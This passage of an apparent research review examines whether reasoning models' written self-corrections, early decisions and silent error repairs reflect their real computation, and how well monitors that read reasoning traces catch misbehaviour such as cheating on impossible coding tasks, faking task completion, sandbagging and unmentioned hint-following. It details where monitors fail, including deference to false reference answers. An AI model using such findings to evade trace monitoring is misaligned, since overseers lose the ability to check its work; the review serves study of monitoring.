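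Kang and colleagues also swapped in the altered values at different layers of the network. The model followed the change most often when they intervened in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave its original answer when they intervened earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and make the model rely on other information. If so, a step that matters in ordinary use could appear unimportant only because someone had altered it. The changes Zhao and colleagues made could have lowered their scores in the same way. However, adding three-digit numbers is easy enough to do without written steps, so models may switch to other information less often on harder tasks.

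### Corrections that change the answer

Resampling avoids both forced answers and altered numbers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence S in a trace, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence T with a different meaning. The importance of S is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, measured as KL divergence:

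$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

This measure compares the final answer when the trace contains a given sentence with the final answer when a different sentence replaces it. By that comparison, sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, including backtracks, mattered more than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues used forced answers on the same traces, calculations mattered most. The difference is likely because a plan often determines which calculations follow. The model can redo a missing calculation, but a different plan may lead to a different answer.

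In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits (110). As the model continued with this approach, its chance of eventually answering correctly fell steadily, then jumped when it switched to converting the number to decimal first. The conversion led to 19, the right answer. The model then identified the conflict with its earlier 20, rechecked the arithmetic, and worked out why 20 was wrong. Forcing an immediate answer at the switch would have missed the switch's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

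Bogdan and colleagues used only ten problems, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so a single decision could easily change the result. They also left out every sentence after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of continuations, which excluded the redundant checking that dominates the experiment on grade-school mathematics. Their uncertainty category includes confusion as well as backtracking, and they count a sentence as important even if it makes the answer worse.

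Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), reasoning models often regenerate an idea later in the trace after an experimenter has removed it. If the experimenter removes "let me check the conversion" and the model writes the same thing three sentences later, the answer stays the same, even though the check was essential. The paper proposes measuring what happens when the idea never reappears in the trace.

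*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* gives causal evidence about checks in particular. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the puzzles. The researchers corrected mistaken checks in some traces and corrupted correct ones in others, and found that the checks affected whether the final solution was right. They also found a small set of network components that strongly influenced checking.

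Corrupting a check is a different test from removing it, because a false verdict can lead a model to abandon a correct answer it would have kept without any check. In the experiment, corrupting checks showed that the models use the checks' verdicts, while correcting mistaken checks gave better evidence that good checking improves the answer.

Two other experiments suggest that a few token choices can have a large effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. The base model then wrote the solutions again, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model briefly took over from a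 base model at selected points. Words that mark planning made up 1.9% of the base model's classified tokens but 33.3% of the tokens where the reasoning model took over. The reasoning model often stopped briefly to check something, and then the base model continued.

Neither experiment isolates backtracking, since many of the borrowed tokens could instead set up a plan or choose a method. But both show that a behaviour can be rare in the text and still decide the outcome, so backtracking could matter even though few sentences backtrack.

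### Corrections in right and wrong traces

Correlational studies can show when self-correction accompanies success. In the 6,000 AIME traces of *The Shape of Overthinking*, almost every trace, right or wrong, contained at least one backtrack above a fairly low severity threshold, but the timing differed. On the 2024 problems, the first such backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line had a 4% to 5% chance of being such a backtrack if the answer was correct, compared with 21% to 25% if it was wrong.

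An isolated early repair is therefore compatible with a correct answer, while a cluster of late ones suggests a wrong one. But the backtracks may not have caused the wrong answers. Hard problems probably produce both, and a model still stuck near the end can be expected to keep revising. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the traces also labelled them, though with its reasoning mode switched off.

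Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions. They used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 models, and for each behaviour they calculated how much more often a response was correct when the behaviour was present:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

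Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the ordinary models. But the lift of self-correction in language models was only 12.4 percentage points, far below the 79.6 points for expressing confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. The lift also shrank as models grew. In one family of models that handle images, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3% of responses.

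These averages mix easy and hard questions. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight attempts at the same question by one 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, attempts with self-correction were correct 26.7 percentage points more often than attempts without it. Among traces with at least one detected failure, the difference was 39 points.

That last figure suggests that self-correction helps most when a trace contains an error. Part of the association is expected, however, because a trace that contains an error and ends with the right answer must usually have corrected the error somewhere. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a successful revision as a correction. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that visible corrections never affect the answer.

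### How accuracy can stay the same

Average accuracy can stay level even if corrections decide many individual answers. Suppose that backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one in a share g of traces, and a right answer into a wrong one in a share b. Removing a fraction r of the backtracking, at random, then changes accuracy by roughly

$$\Delta \approx r\,(b - g)$$

If g is 6%, b is 4% and r is one half, accuracy falls by only one point, although backtracking determined the answer in 10% of the traces. A drop that small is hard to detect, because with 500 problems and an accuracy of 80%, two independent runs can differ by about 5 points by chance. Even if backtracking never did harm, the expected loss would be 3 points, which is still within that range. Using the same problems in both runs reduces the noise somewhat, but a result of "no change" still needs a margin of error before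 it can rule out an effect of this size.

Such rescues are probably uncommon, since most of Cheng and colleagues' traces contained only one distinct answer. They could be somewhat more common than that suggests, because a correction can fix a step before the model proposes an answer.

The word "Wait" by itself is therefore weak evidence of real checking. Comparing the text before and after it gives a monitor better evidence. If the trace changes 398 to 408 and then uses 408 to calculate the bill, the correction affected the result. If the model writes "Wait, let me check" and finds the same total, the trace provides little evidence of how carefully the model checks.

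A second explanation is that the remaining half of the backtracks accounted for most of the useful corrections. Removing the internal signal might eliminate routine checks that depend on its small effect and leave those prompted by overwhelming evidence of an error. Models can also have more than one way to correct themselves. The larger model often still corrected itself after Lee and colleagues switched off its verification heads. A monitor would be wrong to dismiss every visible correction just because half of them were dispensable. A more informative experiment would select traces in which the model changed from a wrong answer to a right one, remove the signal just before the change, and count how often the wrong answer remains.

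The third explanation is that many test problems leave little to correct. A model that nearly always gets a problem right the first time can lose its checks without becoming less accurate. The distilled models' losses on AIME 2025 suggest that removing checks can do more harm on harder problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* (Khullar and Panda) similarly argues that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, even though its traces contain more than the task requires. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. A developer who monitors coding agents shouldn't assume that their corrections also have little effect, because an agent on a long task has many more opportunities to make a mistake.

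These explanations can all be true at once, and *Backtracking is Decorative* is consistent with any of them. Its title overstates its main result, which is that models can do without about half of their backtracking on the tasks tested. This result gives good reason to doubt that reasoning models are accurate because they backtrack often, but much less reason to think that any particular correction had no effect on the answer.

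The ignored checks that Zhao and colleagues found are a separate problem, because the text contains a sound check but the answer doesn't follow from it. In arithmetic, a monitor can catch this by comparing the check with the answer. If a coding agent writes "I ran the tests again and they pass", the monitor can look for the test run in the log. But if the agent writes "Wait, am I allowed to edit this file? Yes, the instructions cover it", there may be no log entry, and the monitor's only evidence that the agent considered the question before editing the file is the agent's own statement.

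## Early decisions and silent corrections that the text leaves out

A coding agent's decision to edit a file may already be set in the network before the agent writes out the question of whether it is allowed to. A reader of the trace would assume that the decision was still open. A trace can also leave out a correction, if a model makes a mistake and later continues from the right value without mentioning the error.

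### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early decisions in five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, and they reason step by step when prompted to. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether a story contains an anachronism (an iPhone at Iwo Jima, for example). The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the hidden state at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers, and used this direction to predict the model's final answer to new questions.

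The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for anachronisms and for questions about acceptable behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. The largest model also gained most from written reasoning on logical deduction, where its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%, compared with a rise from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. An early answer therefore seems easiest to detect on tasks where the model hardly needs to reason.

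Detecting the correct answer, which the model usually gives, can't fully explain the probe's success. The smallest model got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988, so it must have predicted many of the wrong answers too. However, Cox and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions, which might have learned to predict the same mistakes.

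"Decision" may also be too strong a word for the early answer the probe found, which seems to be a default that the text can override. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But when they substituted false reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task changed.

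Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answer. The researchers had a judge model classify the reasoning that came with the wrong answers. In a random sample of 200 such cases, the reasoning in 47 was valid but started from invented facts. One model justified its verdict on a sentence about Lionel Messi by writing that Messi is a basketball player. Another 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and 108 had both false premises and a bad inference. The judge called the remaining five sound, presumably by mistake. A monitor could notice the bad inferences, which appeared in about three quarters of the sample, without knowing any facts about the subject. The steering also acted on the words of the answer itself, so it may have reversed some answers without first changing an early decision.

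The method worked much worse on gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model in the study. The AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering reversed barely more answers than random steering did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out most answers in the trace. That would be good news for monitoring, but the evidence comes from one model and one way of steering.

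### Choosing a tool before thinking about it

Reasoning models seem to lean toward some actions before they start reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of software tools. After reasoning, the model either called a tool or replied without one. A probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

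Probes did worse about 5% of the way into the trace, but their predictions were nearly perfect again by the end. Predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time. For up to a fifth of requests, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early probe was wrong. Much of the decision may also be predictable from the prompt alone. One benchmark mixes requests that a listed tool can serve with requests that none of the tools fits, so a reader who checks for a match could predict most of the choices. As with the chat models, the study doesn't compare the probes with such a reader.

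Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered along the direction that separates calling a tool from not calling one. At the strongest setting, this caused a tool call in 21% to 79% of cases where the model would not have made one, and prevented 11% to 58% of the calls it would have made. Steering along directions from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation sizes, changed no decisions.

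The push probably worked partly through the reasoning text. On one benchmark, the strongest push produced new calls in 62% of cases when Qwen3 reasoned first, but in 29% when its reasoning mode was off. If the trace only justified a decision already made, reasoning should not make that decision easier to reverse. However, the longer text also gave the push more tokens to act on.

Two judge models compared the steered traces with the normal ones. Across both tested models and benchmarks, the judges agreed on the label for 161 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" to be played, but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained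 that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it noticed the same problem, wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", and set the volume to 100.

Prevented calls looked different, with visible hedging or wavering in 61 of the 88 on which the judges agreed and a fluent argument with no sign of conflict in 23. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The unsteered model called the search tool after five sentences. The steered model noted that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as a sample city, wrote "Wait", questioned whether a state was needed too, and asked the user for more details.

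For self-correction, the salon trace is more troubling than the one about the song. Anyone can see that setting the volume doesn't play a song, but a careful assistant might well ask which state Pleasanton is in. A monitor would probably accept that as the reason for the turn, although the same model made the call without hesitation when nobody was steering it. The stated reason could still be true, because steering may have made the model more doubtful, and doubt about the city may then have led it to drop the call. In that case, the trace includes a real cause of the decision but omits the steering that produced the doubt.

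### Early leanings without steering

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for after-the-fact justification in models that nobody had steered. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, each with exactly one correct "yes". One pair asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning from the hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200 runs, and in one of these it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places so far apart.

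The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Probes showed that the leaning was partly encoded before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question could also cause these results by affecting which facts a model recalls. The rates cover only factual comparisons and models from 2025 or earlier, but they suggest that strong, systematic justification of this kind is uncommon in reasoning models without steering.

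### Steps written after the answer has settled

An answer can also settle partway through a trace, as the experiment on grade-school problems showed. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this step by step in nine models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step, and counted the answer as settled internally if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also recorded whether the text had stated the correct answer by then. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

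Li and colleagues' software flagged mismatches, 58.0% of which came at steps where the internal probability barely moved. They interpret these steps as text that the model wrote after it had already committed to an answer. Their measure doesn't quite establish this, because it also flags steps where the text has already stated the answer but the logit lens shows a low probability, and that probability can stay flat too. About 85% of the flagged steps came from traces in which the internal answer did not precede the written one by two steps or more, so the lens may have missed the answer at many of them.

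Their interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps that only this detector had flagged changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. These results agree with the removal studies, in which many written steps had little effect on the answer.

Li and colleagues also asked three judge models to classify traces, and only 24% of the judges' majority verdicts matched the software's labels. They take this as a sign that steps written after the decision look like ordinary reasoning. That may be true, but the judges labelled whole traces and the software labelled single steps, so the two would often have disagreed anyway.

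One of the study's categories, "silent error correction", accounts for 5.2% of detections. It covers a run of mismatched steps that ends in agreement, with no revision in the text. A trace can meet this definition even if the model never made an error, because the network may have the answer a few steps before the text states it. To find real silent corrections, researchers need to know where the error is.

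### Errors that disappear without comment

The simplest way to be sure that a reasoning trace contains an error is to insert one. Yee, Li and colleagues did this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all released before reasoning models became common. They collected correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed one number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, it must have repaired the error somewhere.

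Three annotators then read the continuations. They counted a repair as acknowledged if the model named the error, redid the calculation or stated the correct value right after the wrong one. Otherwise, the repair was unacknowledged. The invented trace that continues from 398 with "17 × 24 is 408" would count as acknowledged even without the "Wait". The table gives the results for GSM8K, the hardest of the four problem sets, as percentages of all continuations:

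| Model | Change to the number | Repaired | Acknowledged | Unacknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

In one published example of a silent correction, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. The model used the wrong figure to calculate Daisy's amount as $173, but then wrote $125 for Samantha in the final sum. It didn't mention the correction or fix Daisy's amount, so its total was $398 instead of $400.

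Yee and colleagues conclude that acknowledged and unacknowledged repairs have separate mechanisms, because the two rates responded differently to the same changes. In GPT-4, larger errors led to more acknowledged repairs and fewer unacknowledged ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 repaired nearly all of the large errors, so an increase in one type of repair had to reduce the other.

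When the study's prompt asked Claude 3 Opus to notice and fix mistakes, the share of acknowledged repairs rose from about 3% to between 12% and 17%, depending on the problem set. The model's silence was therefore partly a habit that a short instruction could change. Training seems to have had a much larger effect. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues on altered additions, gpt-oss-20b openly corrected most of the inserted errors, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

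An inserted error is also not one the model made itself. GPT-4 repaired 95% to 99% of errors when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, but only 26% to 54% when the researchers had repeated the wrong number later. Repair evidently depends on how easily the model can recover the right value. The model may still have that value available after a random sampling error, but probably not if it misunderstood the problem.

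Arcuschin and colleagues searched unedited traces for silent corrections, where a model makes an error and later continues correctly without acknowledging it. They found none that they could distinguish from likely dataset contamination. A model that saw a problem and its solution during training can produce the memorized answer whatever its written steps contain, which looks like a silent correction even though the model never had to detect an error. This negative result doesn't rule out silent corrections, but it does mean that the high rates from 2024 shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary traces.

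### When doubt has to come from outside

A model can also fail to notice an error, in which case the trace omits nothing. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied this in four open-weight chat models from different developers. The models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, the model had to write two percentages: its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step. On a test set of 100 faulty solutions, it picked the exact step in 85.

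On problems that a model solved only some of the time, 2,017 attempts contained an error. The models' average confidence in the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence was little or no better than chance at distinguishing wrong steps from right ones (AUROC 0.500 to 0.561).

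The models did react to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron cut the solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another condition, the original figures stayed and the text added "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error", with the appropriate number. To measure the cost of false alarms, Theron also inserted the two confidence levels after correct steps. The whole experiment produced 27,568 continuations. The table shows the percentage that reached the right answer when the prompt gave no instructions about low confidence:

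| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

A low number was enough to change the outcome, even though it gave no hint of what was wrong. But the models also doubted correct work when told to, so an outside monitor that inserts low confidence has to be right often enough to be worth using. If the insertion gains Δ_error points after wrong steps and loses Δ_clean points after correct ones, the share of justified alarms must exceed

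$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{error}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms must be justified to break even. For Qwen, 36% is enough.

Despite these results, the models may have encoded some doubt about the error without being able to express it as a number. Theron measured written percentages, not hidden states, and probes by Zhang, Chen and colleagues found information about correctness in reasoning models' hidden states. Theron also leaves open whether the models were unable to check the step or were biased toward accepting it because they had just written it. The finding may not apply to reasoning models, which Theron did not test. Kou and colleagues found that one version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after most inserted errors, so at least some models flag errors without an outside prompt.

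Theron's data also bear on silent repair. When Qwen continued from a wrong step with its own confidence figures unchanged, it reached the right answer in 21.4% of continuations, but a keyword search found signs of backtracking in only 1.4%. At least 20% of the continuations therefore reached the right answer without any of the keywords. Some of these may be silent corrections of the model's own errors, which Arcuschin and colleagues failed to find, but there are other possible explanations. The judge sometimes names the wrong step, and if that step is too early, the text up to the cut contains no error. The model can also redo a calculation openly without using the keywords, or make a second error that cancels the first. Reading a few dozen of these continuations would show which explanation is most common.

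### Reversals with no text at all

In the extreme case, a model writes no reasoning, so any change of mind has to happen in its hidden states. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same four layers again and again before it produces a token. If R is this repeated block and C is the final part of the network, the state after loop i and the corresponding output probabilities are

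$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Training varied the number of loops, so C learned to turn the state after any loop into an answer. Each p_i is therefore exactly what the model would output if it stopped at that loop. With an ordinary model, the logit lens gives only an approximation, because the middle layers were never trained to produce an output.

Cui and Ye ran 30 loops on each of 260 multiple-choice questions, with the four options in 25 different orders, and decoded the probabilities after every loop. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three loops in a row and another later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The switch would not appear in the model's output, so a monitor would have to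 read its hidden states to detect it.

In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, and instances with a reversal were 34% more accurate than those without one. Cui and Ye see this as evidence that the model corrects errors. But their breakdown of abandoned options covers only the three wrong answers, whose shares add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, which would be remarkable, or the breakdown omits those cases. Omitting them would make the reversals look more like corrections than they are.

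The same thing may not happen in models that write out their reasoning. A writing model may produce "Wait" because it has just sampled an unlikely number. Huginn samples nothing between loops, so it has no written mistake to react to. Its early preference for "fish" may just be an unfinished calculation, much as the middle layers of an ordinary model can favour a word that the last layers reject. That change happens within a single forward pass, and few people would call it backtracking.

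The tasks are also very different. Huginn chose among four options that were already in the prompt, while a reasoning model may have to retract a step and rebuild everything that followed from it.

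## Tests of monitors that read only the text

An omission from a trace matters for safety if it stops a monitor from detecting something. An influential early study, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), measured only how often models omitted things. The researchers gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor had picked a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

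OpenAI has since shifted the question from whether a trace mentions every influence to whether a monitor can use the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presented OpenAI's suite of tests in December 2025. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model will do harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the trace, since even a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

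A trace can be incomplete and still easy to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the calculation.

### What OpenAI's suite measures

The suite has 13 evaluations of three types. Outcome tests use tasks where the result proves what the model did. For example, if a model's program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

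Process tests check whether a monitor can recognize how the model solved a problem. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) from the distance it travels and its average lifetime. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer, all using relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly taken one of them, so the monitor should find that route in the trace.

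Intervention tests change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the model. Hint questions like Anthropic's are one example, though Guan and colleagues call them relatively simple and unrealistic. In a more natural test, the model diagnoses a patient, and some prompts include the patient's own guess. The researchers tell the monitor in every run that the model saw the guess, even when it didn't, so the monitor has to find its evidence in what the model wrote.

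For outcome tests, the score multiplies the true-positive rate (TPR) by the true-negative rate (TNR), which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. If a monitor treats the word "wait" as a sign of an arithmetic error, the rates that Kou and colleagues measured give it a score of 0.737 × 0.746, or about 0.55.

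Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms would be false in practice, and neither does the AUROC.

Intervention tests need a modified score, because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Suppose that a model picks the hinted answer in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. Some of the 85% would have picked that answer anyway. If p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the hint, the hint must account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

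$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71$$

If the monitor flags a share q of these answers, its score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{q}{R}\Big) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_1 \times \text{TNR}_0}$$

TNR₁ covers runs in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer, and TNR₀ covers runs without the hint. The monitor shouldn't raise an alarm in either case.

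This is a lenient standard. The figures of 25% and 85% would arise if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options. The hint would then have caused 94% of the hinted answers, but a monitor needs to flag only 71% of them for a full score, so it could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

A monitor might also score well on the test by flagging every trace that mentions the hint and ends with the hinted answer. Guan and colleagues checked for this with handwritten traces in which the model mentions the hint but reaches its answer for other reasons. The monitor rarely flagged them, so its flags seem to depend partly on whether the hint affected the answer.

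### Reading the trace works better than reading actions

GPT-5 Thinking was a much better monitor when it saw only the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. This is a strong result because the chain of thought alone didn't show the monitor what the model had actually done. Monitors generally did best when they saw everything the model had produced. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor, both across models and when the same model used more reasoning effort.

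Results varied a lot between tests. In most outcome tests, the monitor caught nearly all the misbehaviour. It caught less in a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because an image or a tool was missing. The only misbehaviour in these tasks was pretending to have done them, which takes hardly any reasoning, and some traces contained no sign of it. This fits the argument that models need to write out only the reasoning that is too hard to do in a single pass. OpenAI reports that monitorability was also very low in tests of whether a model agrees with a user's view of a personal conflict to please them.

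Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces of the models compared, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding about hints. But all the monitors were OpenAI models. They may have been better at reading traces from other OpenAI models, so the ranking of companies is less reliable than the comparison between traces and actions.

Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in training and then mostly held steady, roughly tracking the length of the traces. They later found that a statistical artefact had caused an apparent collapse in one run on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. By that stage the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as cases the monitor should have caught. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the intervention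 had an effect and scores the monitor on the rest.

This kind of artefact could easily affect tests of self-correction, where the behaviour is rare and random draws decide many individual cases.

### Judging whether the reasoning is sound

Checking an argument is harder than noticing "Let's hack", which takes little expertise. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found that many monitors check arguments badly. The researchers collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and language models labelled whether each answer was correct and where the first false step was, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Eight monitors then read the solutions and tried to find the first error.

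The table gives results for five of the monitors when they had no reference answer. The last column applies OpenAI's score to these figures:

| Monitor | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces passed | TPR × TNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.08 |

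The best monitor is useful, while Qwen3 does no better than chance. DeepSeek flagged almost everything, so it looks excellent if one counts only the errors it caught. On average, the eight monitors flagged exactly the right step in only 26% of flawed traces. That figure may understate their accuracy a little, since the physicists and the language models had themselves picked the same step in only about half of the cases where both named one.

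Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, from 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from traces with a wrong answer, where a monitor can detect an error without reading the argument. In the 24 traces with a right answer and a flawed argument, the monitors caught no more errors than before.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces the same and changed the answer they described as correct. When they presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, the share of flawed traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error without a reference answer. When given the false confirmation, the same monitor passed the trace in 98 of those cases.

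The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct, monitors flagged many sound traces. In 83% of the new flags, the monitors marked a particular reasoning step as wrong instead of just noting that the answers differed.

This matters for coding agents because passing tests also serve as confirmation. If monitors treat passing tests like a certified answer, they may be least critical of an agent that cheated to pass. The physics experiment did not show this for coding agents, but a developer could check by hiding the test results from the monitor.

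The errors in the 24 flawed arguments with right answers were mostly harmless. In eight arguments, the model either repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach it later dropped. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was too small to affect the answer. Only two traces had a serious gap in the argument that supported the answer. Without a reference answer, the monitors flagged an average of 45% of the repaired or exploratory errors. Yeadon and colleagues count the rest as misses, but a safety monitor has little reason to flag a mistake the model has already fixed.

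### Models that need less written reasoning

In December 2025, OpenAI's results gave little reason to expect chain-of-thought monitorability to fall. Within a year, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described "a substantial decrease" in it, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter traces can't explain the whole drop. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring traces has "no good substitute now".

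In November 2026, OpenAI looked for causes using two indirect measures that it calls imperfect. One is a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which improves with better text prediction and with some changes to the network's architecture. The other is controllability, a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

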